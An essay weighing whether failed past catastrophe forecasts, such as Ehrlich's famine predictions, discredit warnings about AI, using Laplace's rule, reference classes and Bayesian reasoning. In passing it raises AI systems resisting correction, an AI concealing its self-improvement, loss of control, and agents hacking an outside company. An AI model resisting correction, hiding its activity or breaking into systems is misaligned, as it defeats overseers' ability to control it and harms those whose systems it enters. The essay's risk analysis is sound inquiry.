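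A third reader argued that people have made dire predictions about almost every new technology and that nearly all were wrong. The reader concluded that we should start by thinking AI almost certainly won't kill everyone, and then look at the evidence. This is the class form of the argument with a modest conclusion, and we can put a number on it.

### Turning failures into a base rate

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule in the 18th century for estimating the chance of an event from its past record:

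chance next time = (hits + 1) / (trials + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from zero when the record is short. After three false alarms and no correct warnings, the rule gives the next warning a (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20 percent, chance of being correct.

Laplace's rule gives a 1/50, or 2 percent, chance that a new warning is true when applied to the 48 expired forecasts of climate catastrophe, all of which failed. The chance is about 4 percent using Green and Armstrong's 26 failed alarms, and 58 percent using Mazur's 31 controversies, 18 of which involved a true warning. So a long run of failures can justify a low starting estimate, but the reliability of that estimate depends on the list of past warnings used.

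Laplace's rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which the 48 forecasts are not. Some came from the same people, and many probably relied on the same reasoning. When several forecasts fail because they share a faulty argument, their failures are evidence of only one fault. Nobody has worked out how many separate arguments there were, but if there were only five and all of them failed, the rule would give 1/7, or about 14 percent, which is seven times the first answer.

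The rule also gives every event a chance of 1/2 when there have been no trials, which is much too high for the end of civilization. A common alternative adds half a hit and one trial to the counts, which gives 1 percent after 48 failures and 8 percent after five.

Both versions may still start with too high a probability. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the common assumption that an unprecedented disaster must have at least a 1 or 5 percent chance because much smaller ones have happened. Someone who agrees might start at 1 in 10,000. Forty-eight failed predictions would hardly change that estimate, so the person's doubt about the new warning would come from the starting estimate rather than the earlier failures.

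### Which cases belong in the class?

Laplace's rule does not determine which trials to count, and in the case of AI, people disagree about this more than about the arithmetic. Skeptics tend to count new technologies. One of Alexander's readers replied that earlier technologies were tools that did nothing unless people used them, whereas an AI with its own goals would be more like a new species. The relevant precedent would then be the arrival of humans, after which many large animal species died out. Another reader cited the Neanderthals, though changes in climate and interbreeding with our ancestors may also explain their disappearance.

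The starting estimate depends heavily on the reference class. When one researcher collected dozens of possible reference classes for AI, the starting estimates for human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Species that died out after a more capable one appeared gave an average of about 7 percent. Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and exploding stars, gave about 0.005 percent. Inventions that had once seemed threatening gave about 4 percent, but that figure came mostly from a formula like Laplace's, because no invention has caused human extinction.

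Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, conclude that none of these classes is suitable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they explain that past cases are a good guide to a new one only when a similar process produced them. Coin tosses are an ideal case. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers an insurer counts, but they are still accurate enough for insurance.

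Political events are harder to compare with past cases, but Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent, could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction caused by AI is far more unusual. They write that past extinctions and industrial revolutions contain no information about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

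Scientists can sometimes estimate the risk of an event that has no precedent. No asteroid has ever threatened to wipe out a human civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. They can also calculate how much dust it would take to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. But researchers have no comparable theory of how a society loses control of an AI.

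### Can quiet years settle the matter?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) makes a related argument that the passing of time without a catastrophe is weak evidence. People who expect a superintelligent AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to be safe both predict uneventful years until someone builds one. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable such a year is under one theory than the other, is therefore close to 1, so both sides should believe almost exactly what they believed before.

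New events can even make the two sides disagree more. If an AI finds many security holes in widely used software, one person may see it as a dangerous weapon and another may see it as a way to repair the software.

A commenter objected by imagining aliens whose planet has never been struck by a meteor. If they saw one the size of the Moon approaching, they could use physics to predict what it would do. The commenter argued that people can likewise learn a great deal about the danger of AI from what they know about algorithms, economics and politics. The essay's author replied that the aliens agree about the physics, while people disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe or why it wouldn't.

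The author is right that years without a catastrophe are weak evidence, but the two sides disagree about some of what would happen before one. They may differ, for example, on whether AI systems will resist correction, or how quickly companies will fix the faults they find. The author proposes that they agree in advance on these early signs and what they would mean. Without an agreement, each side can claim afterwards to have expected whatever happened.

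Forecasters' records are of limited help in judging warnings of extinction. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argued that stating probabilities lets people track who consistently predicts AI progress well. That is true of progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already described why it doesn't work for extinction. They imagined one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet to be 95 percent sure that the first would score higher, it would take about 100 million forecasts under a common scoring method and about a trillion under another method.

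Someone who excels at predicting elections or test scores may still greatly exaggerate very small risks, and no track record we could realistically collect would show it. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to become AI forecasters. They leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger, partly because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI. That principle is about who should have to justify a policy, and it isn't evidence about AI. One of their readers pointed out that a probability nobody can estimate could be high as well as low.

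If AI catastrophe has no reference class, then the coffee scare, Ehrlich's predictions and the extinction of the Neanderthals are all irrelevant to it. Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent about this, since they criticize the methods behind the estimates and do not cite old alarms as proof that the new one is false.

### Why nobody can record a fulfilled extinction warning

Rode and Fischbeck also noted that any list of past warnings can include extinction warnings only as failures, because no one would be left to record one that came true. This skew in the evidence is called an observation selection effect.

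*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) quotes a version of this argument by the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not show that natural disasters capable of ending it are very rare, because observers will always find that their own planet survived. If intelligent life takes long enough to evolve, we could not rule out with 99 percent confidence that planets in a typical region lose all their life every thousand years and that ours has just been very lucky.

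Thomas thinks this goes too far. Our evidence includes the fact that no such disaster has happened here, which would be much less likely if the disasters were common. He accepts that, among planets that survive, the record will tend to understate the true risk. But survival is itself evidence that the risk is low, and in his analysis the two effects cancel out, so the historical record is a fair guide.

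How much humanity's survival so far should reassure us depends on how many past inventions could have killed everyone. Suppose there were ten. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, humanity would have had a 99 percent chance of surviving all ten. If each had a 1 in 3 chance, the probability would be under 2 percent. Survival would therefore be about 57 times as likely under the lower risk. But perhaps only nuclear weapons have had that capability, in which case there has been one trial, and survival is only 1.5 times as likely under the lower risk. Trains and coffee also frightened people, but they would not count as trials because they could not have killed everyone.

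One of Alexander's readers suggested counting near misses instead, which leave witnesses who can report them. If there is about one disaster like the Titanic for every 100 near misses at sea, then a period with ten near misses had roughly a 10 percent chance of a disaster. The reader half remembered these figures from a lecture and doubted that anyone could find the right ratio for AI.

Survivorship bias does not excuse Ehrlich's failed prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve. The world had about 3.7 billion people in 1970, so if he had been right, more than 3 billion would have survived to record the famine.

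Even a failed forecast of extinction is some evidence against the forecaster's judgment, and the more confident the forecast, the stronger the evidence. If Yudkowsky had given a 90 percent chance that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, our survival would be strong evidence against his judgment, but it would be very weak evidence if he had given a 5 percent chance.

### What is an unreliable person's warning worth?

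For the warner form of the argument, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much a bad record matters:

new odds of danger = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the chance that the person would warn of the danger if it were real, divided by the chance that they would warn if it were not.

Imagine 1,000 possible dangers, of which 50 are real, so that each has a 5 percent chance of being real before anyone gives a warning. A careful warner raises the alarm about 90 percent of the real dangers and 10 percent of the others, which makes 45 true warnings and 95 false ones. A habitual alarmist warns about 95 percent of the real dangers but also about 80 percent of the others.

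| | Careful warner | Habitual alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a warning | 9 | 1.2 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 32% | 6% |
| Chance of danger if the person stays silent | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Share of the person's warnings that are false | 68% | 94% |

A poor record makes a warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't show that we are safe. The alarmist's warning raises the estimate only from 5 percent to 6. It would lower the estimate only if the alarmist warned more often when there was no danger than when there was, and hardly anyone does that.

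A bad record can justify lowering a belief if the person had trusted the warner until then. Someone who mistook the alarmist for a careful judge would have gone up to 32 percent, and should return to 6 percent on learning the truth. People who believed a famine was coming only because Ehrlich said so should have lowered their belief in the same way. His record gave people who had never relied on his word no reason to change theirs.

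The last row of the table shows that even the careful warner is wrong more than two-thirds of the time, because real dangers are rare and harmless cases give many more chances to be wrong. That rate is close to the false alarm ratio for American tornado warnings. A list of someone's failed warnings therefore can't show whether the person is careful or an alarmist. One would also need to know how often the person looked at a possible danger and stayed silent.

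A reader of Alexander's essay argued that if the people who fear AI had a general habit of alarm, they would presumably fear other new technologies too, but most of them are enthusiastic about technology apart from AI. Another reader replied that they had been wrong about AI itself, and cited OpenAI's caution about GPT-2. Ehrlich more clearly had a general habit of alarm, since he warned about food, metals, the oceans and much else, and rarely said that a feared problem had turned out to be minor.

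The answers also depend on the assumed starting figure of 5 percent. If the chance of danger before the warning were 0.1 percent, the careful warner would raise it to only 0.9 percent.

Support from additional experts can raise the estimate, but only if they reached their views separately. Two careful warners who had investigated the danger independently would raise it from 5 percent to about 81 percent. If the second had only read the first one's book, it would stay at 32 percent. So people who count the signatures on a statement about AI, and skeptics who cite a list of 48 failures, should both ask how many separate arguments are behind the total.

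### Early warnings about a rising risk

Some warnings look like failures because cautious people gave them early. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander describes a patient who wants to take an untested drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient says the doctor has been wrong three times, then takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

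The doctor said only that 100 milligrams might be fatal, and the chance of harm rose with each dose. Alexander applies the same reasoning to the worry that sending Ukraine new weapons might provoke Russia into using a nuclear bomb. Suppose we consider two theories equally likely. Under one, sending each new type of weapon has a 2 percent chance of provoking a nuclear attack, and under the other it has none. After three types of weapon and no attack, the probability of the first theory has fallen only from 50 percent to 48.5 percent. People who declare that the cautious side has lost the argument are concluding far too much from three cases.

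Alexander thinks the dispute over AI is similar. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required safety testing for AI models somewhat larger than the largest that existed. Opponents said people had worried about earlier, smaller models, which turned out to be harmless. Alexander replied that it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists, so it makes sense to keep checking, even though the first few checks will probably find nothing.

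He also explains when to stop listening. In his example, Penny Panic announces before every election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. The risk doesn't rise with each election, so her warnings are not like the doctor's. If she puts the chance at 90 percent, a listener whose own estimate is near zero but who initially thinks she is equally likely to be right should start at 45 percent. After three Republican terms without a dictatorship, the listener's estimate should fall to 0.09 percent. If Penny had said 2 percent, those three terms would barely have damaged her credibility.

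Ehrlich was nearly certain about what would happen in a single decade, so he lost his credibility quickly and fairly. But someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years has hardly been tested after one or two years.

However, the drug comparison assumes that AI becomes dangerous at some level, which skeptics deny. Any drug is poisonous at some dose, so the patient and doctor are arguing only about where the limit is. Alexander's assumption now looks justified for hacking, since OpenAI's agents have broken into an outside company. But skeptics dispute whether any level of AI would kill everyone, and a person who doubts this has no reason to assume that the risk rises toward certainty as AI becomes more capable. The comparison also leaves out the harm caution can do, since a patient with a fatal illness might be right to take the larger dose.

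### When the new warning repeats the old error

Old failures are most useful when they reveal a mistake that someone is making again. In *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018), the neurologist and science blogger Steven Novella responded to an interview in which Ehrlich called the collapse of civilization a "near certainty" within decades. Novella wrote that Ehrlich's earlier error did not show that he was wrong now, but was a reason for skepticism because he "may be laboring under the same false premises."

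Novella identified two such premises. Ehrlich had treated the world's resources as fixed and had assumed that current trends would continue. The Green Revolution contradicted both assumptions almost immediately. In the new interview, Ehrlich made a similar assumption when he suggested that falling sperm counts might solve the population problem. Novella replied that nobody knew the cause of the decline and that it would probably level off.

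Novella expected Ehrlich's latest predictions to fail too, "because thoughtful people anticipated possible problems and worked on solutions." Earlier problems had also taken work to solve. Plant breeders had to work at raising harvests, and programmers spent years repairing the Y2K bug. His optimism therefore depends on people taking at least some warnings seriously. If everyone used Ehrlich's failure as a reason to ignore the next problem, they would remove one of the causes of the earlier success.

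Novella's approach suggests the strongest form of the argument from failed predictions:

1. The old forecast failed because it left something out.
2. The new warning leaves out the same thing.
3. In the new case, that thing is again strong enough to prevent the harm.

This argument gives a reason to expect the new warning to fail, which a list of old quotations does not. Ehrlich left out adaptation, including the search for substitutes that Julian Simon described. The third premise needs its own evidence, and people who cite Ehrlich often leave it out.

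Some climate warnings do repeat his error. People who presented the RCP8.5 scenario as business as usual overlooked how far cheap renewable energy and new policies would reduce coal use. People can make a similar mistake with forecasts of flooding. In 2014 Jochen Hinkel and colleagues estimated that, if nobody improved coastal defenses, rising seas could flood as much as 4.6 percent of the world's population every year by 2100 and destroy up to 9.3 percent of the world's yearly output. They thought it very unlikely that people would accept such damage when dikes would cost far less, so a headline that gave only those two figures would leave out the response they expected.

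Misjudging how well people adapt does not affect all of climate science. Projections of temperature for a given amount of carbon dioxide don't depend on adaptation, and dikes can't protect coral reefs from warm water.

With AI, the two sides disagree about the second and third premises. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that it is unrealistic to imagine AI systems growing more powerful without safety improving, because companies need controllable products. A warning that depends on this scenario does neglect adaptation. Yudkowsky and others who share his view argue instead that adaptation would fail, because people learn only from mistakes they survive, and they might not survive the first serious loss of control. That argument may be wrong, but Ehrlich's neglect of adaptation doesn't refute it, because it takes adaptation into account.

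The same test applies to reassurances. Superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal level in mathematics much later than it did. Anyone who dismisses a danger because AI still seems far from some ability should check that this judgment does not rely on the same assumption of slow progress.

### How alike are famine, climate and AI?

The table compares Ehrlich's famine forecast, the main projections of climate science and the warnings about AI. The last two columns give the opposing views of AI.

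| | Famine (1968) | Climate | AI, according to those who warn | AI, according to skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Population outruns food | Greenhouse gases trap heat | Systems smarter than people pursue goals that nobody intended | Nobody has shown a route from capable software to extinction |
| Method | One couple's reading of trends | Physical models that researchers have checked against later temperatures | Reasoning, tests of current systems and expert judgment | Guesses, with no reference class or tested theory |
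| Forecaster | A butterfly expert writing about harvests | Climate scientists, though politicians and activists set many of the deadlines | People who invented the technology | People who know software, not how societies respond |
| Stated uncertainty | Almost none | Ranges in scientific reports, often missing from speeches | Anything from a few percent to near certainty | A spread too wide to be useful |
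| Time to adapt | Supposedly none, but farmers raised harvests within a few years | Decades, though some losses are permanent | Possibly none once a system is out of control | Years, because companies can correct each fault as it appears |

Ehrlich's famine predictions and climate warnings differ on almost every point of comparison. His failure therefore gives us very little reason to doubt temperature projections, and somewhat more reason to doubt advocates who predict disasters by a specific date without stating any uncertainty.

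AI warnings are closer to Ehrlich's forecast in method, since neither comes from a model that anyone has tested against the outcome in question. That is a good reason to treat any figure for AI as uncertain. The forecasters themselves differ more, but the skeptics' reply about how societies respond has some force, because Ehrlich misjudged exactly that.

The row on time matters most. If dangerous AI develops over many years and people can learn from a series of small accidents, the warnings may fail for much the same reason as Ehrlich's did. But if an AI could improve itself within months and conceal what it was doing, the Green Revolution would not be a useful precedent. Deciding between these cases requires evidence about the AI systems themselves, which old predictions can't provide.

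### When is it worth acting?

People do not have to settle what they believe before they decide what to do. For Aesop's villagers, the rule was to act when the probability of the harm was greater than *c* divided by *L*, the resources used divided by the loss avoided. That leaves out any harm that the response itself does. If *p* is the probability and *h* the expected harm done by the response, the full rule is:

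*p* × *L* > *c* + *h*

Suppose that a measure would take 3 units of resources and, if the danger were real, would prevent a loss of 300 units. The measure is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is above 1 percent. If the measure would also do 6 units of harm, the threshold rises to 3 percent. Someone who thought the danger 5 percent likely before hearing the warning should support the measure in either case, even if the warning comes only from a habitual alarmist.

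If the measure would take 60 units in all, the threshold becomes 20 percent. The careful warner's warning, which raises the estimate to 32 percent, would then justify the measure, but the alarmist's would not. So a warner's record matters most when the response requires a lot of resources. The chance of danger before anyone gave a warning may already justify a precaution that requires few.

Leaving out *h* can be disastrous. Supporters of coercive population policy thought mainly about the famine they hoped to prevent, and millions of people were forcibly sterilized. The swine flu vaccinations of 1976 may also have harmed healthy people. The warnings behind both policies failed, but the forced sterilizations would have been a terrible wrong even if the famine warning had been correct.

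If we act on a mistaken warning about AI, the largest possible harm is losing or delaying its benefits. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* recounts Nick Bostrom's comparison of building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will eventually die, so even a high risk of catastrophe might be worth accepting if such an AI could greatly extend their lives. Yudkowsky answered with a mocking parable in which people welcome an asteroid because they think it will make them immortal. Bostrom's calculation is based on the interests of people now alive. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations, who would never exist after an extinction, will accept much less risk.

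Narayanan and Kapoor point out a difficulty with that concern for future generations. If the loss is large enough, the rule seems to justify almost any sacrifice, however small the probability. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they might give up for it. When *L* is practically infinite, the result depends entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. People who estimate the probability at 10 percent are not making Pascal's argument, because 10 percent is not a tiny chance. But others may reasonably ask where that estimate came from before they accept a ban based on it.

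Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the danger is negligible. Their rule protects against false alarms, but it excludes precautions that help only if the danger is real. Stockpiling vaccine for an epidemic can be a good decision even if the epidemic never comes and the vaccine is wasted.

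A better approach to uncertain warnings is to look for measures that keep *c* and *h* low and can be extended if the evidence gets worse. The adviser who suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it was proposing such a measure. Storing the vaccine would still have meant paying for production, but it would have spared healthy people the injections. It would also have delayed vaccination if the virus had spread, so the plan was good only if officials could count on detecting the first outbreaks early enough to vaccinate people.
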